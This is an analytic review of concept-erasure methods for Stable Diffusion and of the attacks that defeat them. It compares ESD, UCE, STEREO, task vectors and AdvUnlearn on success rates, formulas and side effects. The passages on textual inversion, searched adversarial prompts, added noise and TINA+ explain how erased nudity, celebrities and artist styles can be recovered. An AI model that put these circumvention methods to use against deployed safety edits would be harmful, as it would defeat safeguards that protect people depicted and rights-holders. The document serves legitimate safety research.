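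Across nine objects, excluding the rarely recognised cassette players, the learned word reached less than half of the unedited model's accuracy in 15 of the 45 tests on weight edits and in none of the 18 tests on guidance methods. Of these 15 weak recoveries, five were with Ablating Concepts, four with Selective Amnesia, three with Forget-Me-Not, two with UCE and one with ESD.

Pham and colleagues found that the Forget-Me-Not models that resisted the attack also drew unrelated subjects poorly. The way Pham and colleagues trained these models may have contributed to this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had published scripts only for people, so Pham and colleagues chose the settings for objects themselves and edited the layers outside cross-attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found that training the whole U-Net broke the model in fewer steps than training only cross-attention, sometimes before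 the model had forgotten the concept. A church score of 0.0% may therefore reflect damage to the model more than precise removal of churches. The evidence shows that a learned word recovered many of the concepts and that some of the models that resisted it were of little use, which is a narrower claim than full circumvention.

### People and styles

For people, Pham and colleagues erased two film actors and used a celebrity detector to check the pictures. The detector recognised the actors in 90.9% of pictures from the unedited model. The October 2023 version of the paper reports that learned words raised the average recognition rate after erasure from 8.15% to 67.13%. The 8.15% covers all seven methods, but the 67.13% matches the average for only four of them: ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The paper's individual results range from 47.0% for Forget-Me-Not to 76.6%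 for Ablating Concepts and average 65.6% across all seven methods, which is close enough to the reported figure that the conclusion still holds.

An artist's style is harder for a classifier to judge, so 50 people rated the pictures. They saw five real works by an artist and then one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the last one was in the same style. Pictures from the erased models averaged 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name and 3.7 when it used the learned word. Scores with the learned word were similar for the three methods that the published appendix reports separately, at 3.55 for Selective Amnesia, 3.66 for Forget-Me-Not and 3.84 for Ablating Concepts. Learned words also scored higher than the artist's name did in the unedited model, perhaps because they were learned directly from six of the artist's works.

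### Why guidance needed a different objective

Ordinary textual inversion failed against negative prompts, and the guidance formula explains why. When the developer uses "church" as the negative prompt, the sampler computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)]$$

Here $c$ contains the text vectors for "church", $c_v$ contains those for the prompt with the learned word, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The weights are unedited, so ordinary textual inversion finds an embedding that acts much like "church". The two predictions in the brackets then nearly cancel, which leaves $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$. This is still a prediction for a church, but without the exaggeration that normally makes the picture follow the prompt.

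Pham and colleagues therefore trained the word to make $\hat\epsilon$ match the prediction that normal guidance would give for "church":

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

Setting the difference to zero and rearranging shows what the learned word has to do:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)=\left(2-\frac{1}{s}\right)[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

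At Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5, the factor is about 1.87. The word must shift the prediction away from the empty prompt almost twice as far as "church" does, so that a church remains after the negative prompt takes effect.

Safe Latent Diffusion's correction includes a momentum term, so its value at one step depends on all the earlier steps. Calculating it exactly during the search would take too much memory, so Pham and colleagues approximated it from evenly spaced steps. They describe Safe Latent Diffusion as the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent, although its medium setting had the highest accuracy after the attack. The difficulty arose mainly at the maximum setting, which can also change the entire content of a picture.

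These two results matter less in practice than those for edited weights, because an attacker with the model files could turn off the guidance and type "church".

### The input-filtering hypothesis

Developers had presented weight edits as more secure than filters and guidance, which users with access to the model can delete. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote of ESD that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is reasonable if circumvention means deleting a safety component, because ESD has no separate component to delete. However, Concept Inversion leaves the edit in place and uses a learned word to generate an erased concept, such as a church.

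Pham and colleagues explain this with their input-filtering hypothesis: developers train and test an edit on the concept's name and a few related prompts, so it may miss other inputs. In the version published at ICLR 2024, they express the idea in terms of probability. Let $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ be the probability that the model produces picture $x$ from input $y$. They believe that current methods lower this probability for pictures of churches only when $y$ is one of certain inputs. A more robust method would lower the overall probability,

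$$P_\theta(x)=\sum_y P(y)\,P_\theta(x\mid y)$$

which nobody can calculate in practice. Even that target would leave a gap if $P(y)$ described only the prompts that people normally write, because a learned embedding would have almost no weight in the sum. Pham and colleagues suggest adversarial training instead: find inputs that bring the concept back, then train the model against them.

Pham and colleagues found further support when words they had learned for Van Gogh's style on erased models also produced the style in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Apparently, these embeddings already worked before the edit, and the edit did not block them. They show examples from ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion. The Safe Latent Diffusion example is not evidence about weight edits, because that method uses the original denoiser. They show no example from UCE, where a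 vector that exactly reverses the edit need not produce the same picture in the original model.

In *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already used textual inversion to test forgetting. They rejected simply deleting a concept's token from the vocabulary, because a user could still recover the concept with a learned embedding. They also used textual inversion to build the Memorization Score, which measures the similarity between the text encoder's output for a concept's name and its output for a word learned from pictures of the concept. For Van Gogh, the similarity fell from 0.916 before erasure to 0.684 afterwards, which they count as successful forgetting.

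But the score measures where the learned word lies, not what the model draws from it. A model could score well because the word that produces Van Gogh's style now lies further from his name. In the test by Pham and colleagues, learned words did bring erased styles back from Forget-Me-Not models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define concept forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content. An edit can meet that definition even if the model can still draw the concept.

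### Finding an old concept or teaching a new one

The main objection to this interpretation is that a learned word may not reveal anything that was in the model. Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for things absent from a model's training data, such as a user's own toy. A word learned from thirty photographs might produce churches in a model that had lost the concept, by combining the model's remaining concepts of towers, stone walls and pointed windows. This matters if success is supposed to prove that the erased concept survived, but not to a developer who only wants to prevent pictures of churches.

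A remark in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) supports the objection. The paper's method, AdvUnlearn, trains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts. A learned word recovered churches in 36% of attempts against it, compared with 6% for searched prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say this is partly because an embedding can take any value, while a prompt must consist of existing tokens. They add that textual inversion can represent "objects not encountered during training". If so, part of its success comes from information in the example pictures.

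Pham and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran two controls. In the first, they used textual inversion to learn words for four film characters on the unedited Stable Diffusion. Searches of LAION-5B, the image collection that the model's training data came from, returned many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or none of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The second control used the pair of small digit models, where a learned word produced worse images of the digit zero if the model had been trained without any.

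Both controls suggest that textual inversion depends on what a model has learned, but they consist of sample pictures without success rates. They are also easier cases for Pham and colleagues' argument than an erased church. A model trained on nine digits has little material to combine, while Stable Diffusion was trained on images of castles, town halls and towers. A viewer will notice if a particular character has the wrong costume, whereas a classifier may accept any building with a steeple as a church. Results that are "much worse" can still include partial successes, so some of the accuracy in the main experiment could come from new combinations.

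Two other observations do not settle the matter either. With the learned words, Pham and colleagues could place the recovered concepts in new scenes about as well as with words learned on the original model, but Gal and colleagues could do the same with toys that their model had never seen. The learned words also worked on the original model, but an embedding that described a church through its parts would probably work there too, because the original model knows the same parts.

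Better evidence comes from models that resist the attack. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues applied textual inversion to models edited with several methods, including the adversarially trained STEREO and two that try to make the concept itself less likely. One, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict noise less accurately in pictures of the concept. The other, task vectors, involves training a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then changing the original weights in the opposite direction.

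| Method | Erased concept, name | Erased concept, learned word | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

If example pictures could teach a model any object, the learned word should have worked against all five. It recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent, although a classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in about half of that model's pictures. General damage can explain part of the failure, but probably not a fall from 71.2% to 0.6%. The high figures for UCE and RECE are therefore due in large part to what those edits left in the model. Some teaching is still possible, because a destructive edit may also remove the related concepts that a learned word could combine into a church.

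A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different attack may still recover the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also tried adding extra noise at each generation step and keeping the image that best matched the concept. After erasure with task vectors, this recovered the concept in 11.0% of cases, compared with 6.2% for the word learned by textual inversion. In some examples it produced a church where both textual inversion and a searched prompt had failed. Textual inversion was the strongest of their tests overall, but it searches only inputs that a single word can represent.

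Two papers argue that most erasure methods cut the link between text and image and leave the visual knowledge in place. *TINA* (2026) describes a learned embedding as a new pathway to that knowledge, so learning a new word need not teach the model the concept again. *TINA+* (2026) tests the argument without any text. On tench, a kind of fish, its attack succeeded in 66% of attempts against STEREO, the method that had held learned words to 6.3% in the test by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. The two experiments used different concepts and measures, but they suggest that a model can resist a learned word and still be able to draw the erased concept.

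## Shallow and deep edits to the denoiser compared

An edit is shallow if it changes the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser, and deep if it changes the layers that process the image. A learned word passes through the cross-attention projections before reaching the rest of the denoiser, so a developer might hope to stop it with a deep edit. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) allows the cleanest comparison because its developers used the same training objective for both kinds of edit.

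### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD trains a model to do by itself what a negative prompt does during sampling. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, and train a second copy, with weights $\theta$. To erase churches, they train the second copy's prediction for the prompt "church" towards a new target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

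The term in brackets is the change that the word "church" makes to the predicted noise, and $\eta$ is the strength of the edit. Suppose the frozen model predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent with an empty prompt and 0.8 with "church". The word adds 0.6, so the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 at strength 1 and 0.2 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.6 at strength 3.

Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. If the edited model reaches its target at strength 1 and still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, its guided prediction is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.6 = −4.3, so typing "church" pushes the picture away from churches.

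Training needs no photographs. The model being trained generates the partly denoised latents from the prompt "church", and the frozen copy provides the two predictions used to compute the target.

The formula comes from a more ambitious aim. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the new model to produce a picture $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

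The more a picture looks like a church to the original model, the rarer it should become. Bayes' rule turns $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ into $P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P_{\theta^*}(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the noisy image's log-probability, and the training target is derived from this relation. The edit is meant to remove churches from every picture, whatever the prompt, but the training changes only the prediction for "church". The loss has no term for other inputs that produce a church.

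Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, trace ESD's weakness to this dependence on the concept's name. They learned embeddings for Van Gogh's style at different distances from the embedding of his name. ESD blocked the style for embeddings close to the name but not for those further away.

### The two variants and their side effects

As originally defined, ESD-x trains only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only its other layers. Later papers sometimes describe ESD-u differently. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes it as training all parameters.

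Gandikota and colleagues based this division on how the layers behave. They generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures, while cross-attention's contribution depended on the word. They therefore recommended ESD-x for a named artist's style, and ESD-u for objects and for content that can appear unprompted.

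Their nudity test supports the second recommendation. They used prompts that mostly did not mention nudity and trained both variants at strength 3. In the category of sexual content, classifiers flagged 35% of pictures from the unedited model, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

The deeper edit did more damage to other subjects. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. *SPEED* (2025) compares the variants on three erased styles and, for each, reports FID on four styles that the model should have kept. FID was worse with ESD-u in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although neither variant consistently changed the erased style more.

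Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing an object class with ESD-u lowered a classifier's accuracy on that class from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, and on the other nine classes from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly (99.6% to 0.4%) but reduced accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches did little harm to the other classes (78.7% to 71.6%) but left most churches recognisable. UCE slightly raised accuracy on the other classes in a test with the same ten objects.

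A stronger edit also does more damage, even at the same location. When ESD-u models were trained to remove nudity with a strength $\eta$ of 1, 3 and 10, nudity fell by 83%, 88% and 92%. The loss of accuracy on unrelated objects grew much faster, from 7% to 14% to 34%.

### Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the original training loss on captioned pictures of the concept:

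$$L_{\text{GA}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

This loss has no minimum because the error can grow without limit, so the developer has to stop training early, before it ruins the model. ESD's loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum when the prediction matches the target.

For task vectors, Pham and colleagues train a copy of the denoiser on pictures of the concept, all with an empty caption, then subtract the change in its weights from the original:

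$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\alpha\tau$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ is the strength. If training raises one weight from 2.00 to 2.10, an edit with a strength of 1.75 lowers it to 2.00 − 1.75 × 0.10 = 1.825. With an empty caption, the change doesn't depend on a particular word.

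Pham and colleagues tested this idea on a model small enough to search almost exhaustively. It drew handwritten digits from prompts that were lists of eight numbers. They measured safety by the coarsest grid of prompts that contained a successful attack:

$$L_{\text{uncond}}=\min\Big\{L:\max_{p\in D_L}P(G(p)\in U)>\varepsilon\Big\}$$

The grid $D_L$ has $L$ evenly spaced values in each of the eight dimensions, $G(p)$ is the picture that prompt $p$ produces, $U$ is the set of unwanted pictures, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated probability. A higher $L_{\text{uncond}}$ means that an attacker must search a finer grid. One erased model had learned to draw other digits when prompted for a zero, but a grid with five values per dimension, or 390,625 prompts, contained a prompt that almost always brought the zero back. The task-vector edit kept the probability of a zero much lower on every grid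 searched. A real text encoder accepts far more inputs than eight numbers can describe, so the result demonstrates the principle but offers no guarantee for Stable Diffusion.

In Stable Diffusion, the edit resisted learned words only when $\alpha$ was high, and a high $\alpha$ harmed unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues reduced the harm by leaving some blocks of the denoiser unedited. The best blocks to edit differed between concepts, so no single depth suited all of them.

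STEREO targets inputs that an ordinary edit misses. Its first stage alternates between erasing the concept and learning a word that brings it back. The second stage starts again from the original model and erases the concept once, using the learned words and an anchor concept that helps preserve other content.

### Seven methods under the same tests

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared UCE, RECE, both ESD variants, STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one concept at a time. The concepts were ten objects (church, English springer spaniel, airliner, garbage truck, parachute, cassette player, chainsaw, tench, French horn and golf ball) and three artists' styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They checked the objects with an image classifier and the styles with CLIP similarity.

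They then tried to bring each concept back in several ways. Textual inversion learned a word from 100 pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiff searched for an adversarial prompt. Two more tests kept the original prompt. In one, the unedited model ran the first five or ten of 50 generation steps, and the erased model finished the picture. In the other, the sampler added extra noise at every step, which allowed generation to reach regions it would normally miss.

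| Method | Name | Learned word | Searched prompt | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
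| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The last column shows accuracy on the twelve concepts that each edit should have preserved, so higher is better. In the other columns, lower is better.

The three methods that best resisted learned words also did the most damage to other concepts. In an extreme case from *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), removing a constraint from the paper's own method lowered the attack success rate to zero but left the model unable to produce coherent images.

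Dividing a method's learned-word accuracy by its accuracy on unrelated concepts gives a rough correction for general damage. The ratio is 95% for UCE, 92% for ESD-x, 81% for RECE, 45% for ESD-u, 12% for STEREO, 10% for task vectors and 1% for gradient ascent. The correction barely changes the methods' ranking, so general damage explains only a small part of the differences.

The half-finished pictures are a useful test because the prompt still names the concept, so the edit should still take effect. After the original model had run the first ten steps, the model edited with UCE completed a recognisable object or style in 62.1% of cases. The model edited with gradient ascent did so in only 3.2%, so the first ten steps alone do not settle the result. Much of the concept in the UCE pictures must have come from the edited model.

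The noise results need more caution. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated pictures with 24 combinations of noise settings and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept, so part of the rise comes from having more attempts. They also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased model a positive chance of drawing the concept. The measured rates are better evidence, because the proof assumes the model retains some trace of the concept and a positive chance can still be negligible. An ordinary random sampler, without the extra noise, already gave 20.4% for ESD-x, 16.9% for UCE and 13.0% for ESD-u.

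Another test, inpainting, separated the methods less clearly. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and let each model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of pictures from the unedited model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those from the erased models. But the square covered only about a fifth of the picture, so a classifier may recognise a church from its visible roof and walls. The CLIP scores are more useful because they were calculated for the filled area alone. The scores were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO.

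### Location and objective

Only the comparison between ESD-x and ESD-u isolates the effect of the edit's location reasonably well, because Lu and colleagues trained both for 200 steps with the same loss and learning rate. When the edit was moved out of cross-attention, the rate at which a learned word recovered the erased concept fell from 65.9% to 31.8%, while accuracy on unrelated concepts hardly changed.

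The benefit was much smaller against other attacks. Searched prompts recovered 21.0% from ESD-x and 16.6% from ESD-u, but this difference could be chance, since the published standard deviations are a little over two points for each method. Added noise recovered 30.7% from ESD-x and 27.7% from ESD-u. With half-finished pictures, the gap grew from 5 points after five steps to 18 points after ten. This would fit the reason for editing deeper layers, which is that they continue to process the picture when its content no longer depends much on the text.

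Even this comparison is imperfect, because cross-attention contains far fewer weights than the rest of the denoiser, so 200 steps of training can change an ESD-u model in many more ways. ESD-u also suppressed the concept's own name slightly better. Its advantage may therefore come from the number of trainable weights as well as their position.

The 31.8% figure for deep edits isn't stable either, since the original Concept Inversion experiments recovered 60.1% of objects from ESD models edited outside cross-attention. The two studies used different training schedules, example pictures and sets of concepts, and their results differ by nearly as much as the measured effect of location.

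Changing an edit's objective without moving the edit can also have a large effect. UCE and RECE both rewrite the key and value projections, but RECE also redirects vectors that could undo the edit. Recovery by searched prompts fell from 26.8% with UCE to 7.2% with RECE, a larger drop than from ESD-x to ESD-u. Recovery by learned words, which can take any value, fell less, from 71.2% to 58.2%.

A more direct experiment comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. They suspected that ESD moves the model away from the wrong point: the name of a concept may lie far from the centre of the group of related words, so their predictions change little. They replaced the name in ESD's target with an optimised embedding $c'$:

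$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

The method searches for an embedding $c'$ whose prediction in the original model is close to both the original and the edited model's predictions for the concept's name. The embedding changes as the edit progresses. In a test on nudity, this new target reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiff from 76.05% to 26.06% and that of ordinary test prompts from 20.42% to 6.38%. The experiment measured only attack success, so it does not show how much the new target reduces image quality when it is the only change to ESD.

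Comparisons between ESD and the most robust methods in the table are harder to interpret. Task vectors, for instance, change the denoiser without tying the change to a word, and can alter cross-attention as well as the deeper layers. Depth alone cannot explain their low score of 6.2% against learned words, since ESD-u also edits deep layers and scored 31.8%.

### Redirecting the model or making a concept unlikely

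Lu and colleagues explain the differences with two models of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes which images a prompt produces but leaves the model able to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the concept's unconditional probability, so the model becomes unlikely to draw it whatever the input. They place UCE and both ESD variants in the first group and gradient ascent and task vectors in the second.

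This distinction is separate from location. ESD-u changes deep layers, but its loss concerns a single prompt, and Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance. Gradient ascent also trains on captioned pictures, so its loss doesn't directly measure the probability that the model generates a church without a prompt. Its classification depends more on its effects than on its loss formula.

To observe these effects, Lu and colleagues prompted models with the concept's name at successive stages of an edit. As gradient ascent and task vectors became stronger, the concept gradually degraded and turned into something similar. ESD models changed more abruptly and produced varied pictures, like those a model makes without a prompt. These results agree with the two explanations, but pictures prompted by the concept's name cannot establish what the model could draw by other means.

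Several methods fit neither group well. STEREO resembles removal when the attacker uses text. But when it finished pictures that the original model had started, recovery rose from 3.2% if the original model ran the first five steps to 21.2% if it ran the first ten. Task vectors reached 6.1% in the same test, although they scored almost the same as STEREO against learned words. A plausible reason is that STEREO trains against words that recover the concept, and a half-finished picture of a church contains information that none of those words did.

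Task vectors have a different weakness. For the published version of their study, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the erased concept in noisy latents, then used it to steer generation. According to a summary of their results, this recovered the concept in 30.2% of cases after task vectors and 5.8% after STEREO. The test with half-finished pictures favours task vectors instead, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would choose a different method depending on which one it was.

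Later results weaken the case that STEREO removes the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) tests it with TINA+, the attack that uses no text. In one setting, STEREO held every other listed attack to 0%, but TINA+ succeeded in 94% of attempts. In the nudity-removal tests, TINA+ succeeded in 47.5% of attempts against STEREO and 42.4% against the unedited model. STEREO blocked the text-based attacks but gave no measurable protection against TINA+.

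The method in *VisualErase* redirects the sequence of half-finished images that leads to the concept, rather than only the response to the concept's name. In the paper's tests on styles, TINA+ and learned-word attacks had a 0% success rate, and the models still produced coherent pictures. Erasing Van Gogh's style took 14.2 minutes, compared with 30.0 for STEREO. If these results hold against attacks designed for this method, redirection need not be as fragile as it was in UCE and ESD.

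### Damage to prompts with several parts

Accuracy on single objects can miss some damage. A model may still draw bananas and dogs but fail at "a green banana and a brown dog", because it leaves out the dog or gives it the banana's colour. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 handled such combinations after each of 16 methods had removed nudity. They used harmless prompts from T2I-CompBench++, which covers colours, shapes, textures, numbers and spatial relations, and GenEval, which includes prompts for two objects together.

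The table shows seven of their results. ACE, SPM and EraseDiff are other erasure methods. Erasure success is the share of 200 nudity-related prompts on which the edit worked.

| Method | Erasure success | FID | Mean T2I-CompBench++ score | Both objects correct in GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 17.87 | 0.321 | 35.1% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.24 | 0.324 | 26.8% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 17.96 | 0.287 | 24.0% |
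| MACE | 89.5% | 18.82 | 0.267 | 24.2% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 18.04 | 0.322 | 32.3% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.34 | 0.321 | 34.3% |
| EraseDiff | 100.0% | 73.11 | 0.052 | 0.3% |

ESD lowered the model's score for matching colours to objects by 27.2% on these prompts, while FID rose by only 0.09. UCE erased about as much and kept the model's mean score, but it also reduced accuracy on two-object prompts and on the positions of objects. A developer who checked only FID would have judged the two edits almost equally harmless.

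Komaei Koma and colleagues describe ESD as training the model globally and UCE, MACE and SPM as changing specific layers. Under that division, an edit's location does not predict the damage. MACE and UCE both edit the key and value projections, but MACE lost 16.6% of its mean score, more than ESD's 10.5%, while UCE gained 1.2%. The researchers do not specify which ESD variant they used, so their results cannot show whether ESD-x would have done less harm than ESD-u.

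Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that stronger erasure consistently comes at the expense of composition. EraseDiff clearly fits this pattern, but ACE succeeded on 99.5% of the nudity-related prompts and kept the unedited model's mean score. Those prompts did not come from an attack on the edited models, so ACE's result shows that a developer can suppress a concept in ordinary use without harming composition, but not whether this is possible when someone searches for a way around the edit.

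## Training the text encoder instead of the denoiser

UCE, ESD and most of the other edits described so far change how the denoiser responds to the vectors for "church". A developer can instead train the text encoder so that "church" produces different vectors, and leave the denoiser unchanged. The denoiser can still draw churches as well as before, but the word no longer makes it do so.

Training the text encoder takes less compute than training the denoiser, because Stable Diffusion's encoder has only about a seventh as many parameters. Experiments in 2023 also suggested that one layer of the encoder controls much of what appears in the picture, which is another reason to edit the encoder.

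### Tracing a word through the model

The experiments used causal tracing, a method already used on language models. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add noise to the word embeddings for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture. The third run uses the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers replace one layer's output with what that layer produced in the first run. If the style comes back, that layer can carry enough information to restore it, and the researchers call it causal.

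*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested each layer of Stable Diffusion in this way, with prompts about objects, styles, colours and actions. It used CLIP score to judge whether the picture matched the prompt again. In the U-Net, causal layers were in many places and differed between attributes. For example, the first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects. In the text encoder, only one of the 24 layers restored the picture, and for all four attributes it was the first self-attention layer, at the position of the subject's last token.

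Their editing method, Diff-QuickFix, changes a single matrix in that layer in less than a second. It uses a least-squares formula much like UCE's, which gives "Van Gogh" the same output as a general word such as "painting". The same formula had little effect in the encoder's other self-attention layers. Diff-QuickFix also worked on most paraphrases and misspellings of the artist's name, but the prompt "Starry Night painting" still produced his style. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris.

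The tracing shows only where a change has an effect, although Basu, Zhao and colleagues describe causal layers as places where the model stores knowledge. The first layer may matter because later words and the padding start to read from the subject's position there. If so, restoring a later layer at that position alone would come too late, since the other positions would already have picked up the noise.

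In another experiment, Basu, Zhao and colleagues replaced all the text vectors with noise in the cross-attention layers after a chosen point, then restored the output of one early block that processes only the image. The right objects came back in their example pictures. They therefore warn that an encoder edit leaves the concept in the U-Net, where an optimised prompt might still reach it.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found a single causal layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL, which has two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that such a layer appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

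They then ran a different test, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name and the others the full prompt. Changing the input to two layers was enough to remove a style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three of 70 were enough in SDXL. In the 2023 tracing, which used almost the same model as version 1.5, cross-attention had been largely unimportant. The layer that seems to control a concept therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

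### AdvUnlearn in the encoder and in the U-Net

AdvUnlearn, the adversarially trained method that learned words partly defeated in an earlier comparison, provides the most direct test of this location. It solves two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$p^*=\arg\min_{p'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p)\rVert^2\right]$$

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,p^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde p)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde p)\rVert^2\right]$$

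Here $p$ is a prompt that names the concept, $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\theta$ are the weights being trained. The expression $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)$ includes every step from the prompt to the predicted noise, so $\theta$ can belong to the encoder or the denoiser.

The first line is the attack, which searches for an altered prompt $p'$ that makes the current model predict what the original model predicted for "church". The second line is the defence, which applies ESD's loss to the prompt the attack found, steering the prediction away from the concept. The term with weight $\gamma$ keeps the predictions for harmless prompts $\tilde p$ close to the original model's.

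Zhang and colleagues put a random vector in front of the concept's name and adjust it for 30 steps. They then update the weights once and search for a new vector, because the old one may no longer work. They repeat this 1,000 times. The harmless prompts come from a list of 243, each consisting of "a photo of" followed by an object. A language model removes any prompts related to the erased concept.

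Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training either the U-Net or the text encoder. They then attacked each model with prompts found by UnlearnDiff.

| Method | Trained part | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts only | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
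| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The two ESD rows with the same loss show the largest difference, but the comparison is unfair. An FID of 59.10 means that training the encoder damaged images in general, so some of the attacks probably failed because the model no longer drew anything well. ESD's loss has no term to protect other prompts, which all go through the encoder.

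The AdvUnlearn rows are better evidence. Moving the edit from the U-Net to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate by 44 percentage points, with almost equal FID. That drop is larger than the difference between ESD's shallow and deep versions against learned words, and far larger than their difference against searched prompts.

FID doesn't capture all of the damage, because a model with an altered encoder can draw realistic pictures that don't match the prompt. Applying AdvUnlearn to the encoder lowered the CLIP score from 31.1 to 29.0, compared with 30.2 for ordinary ESD. In one of the paper's examples, after tench (a fish) was erased, the prompt "baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond.

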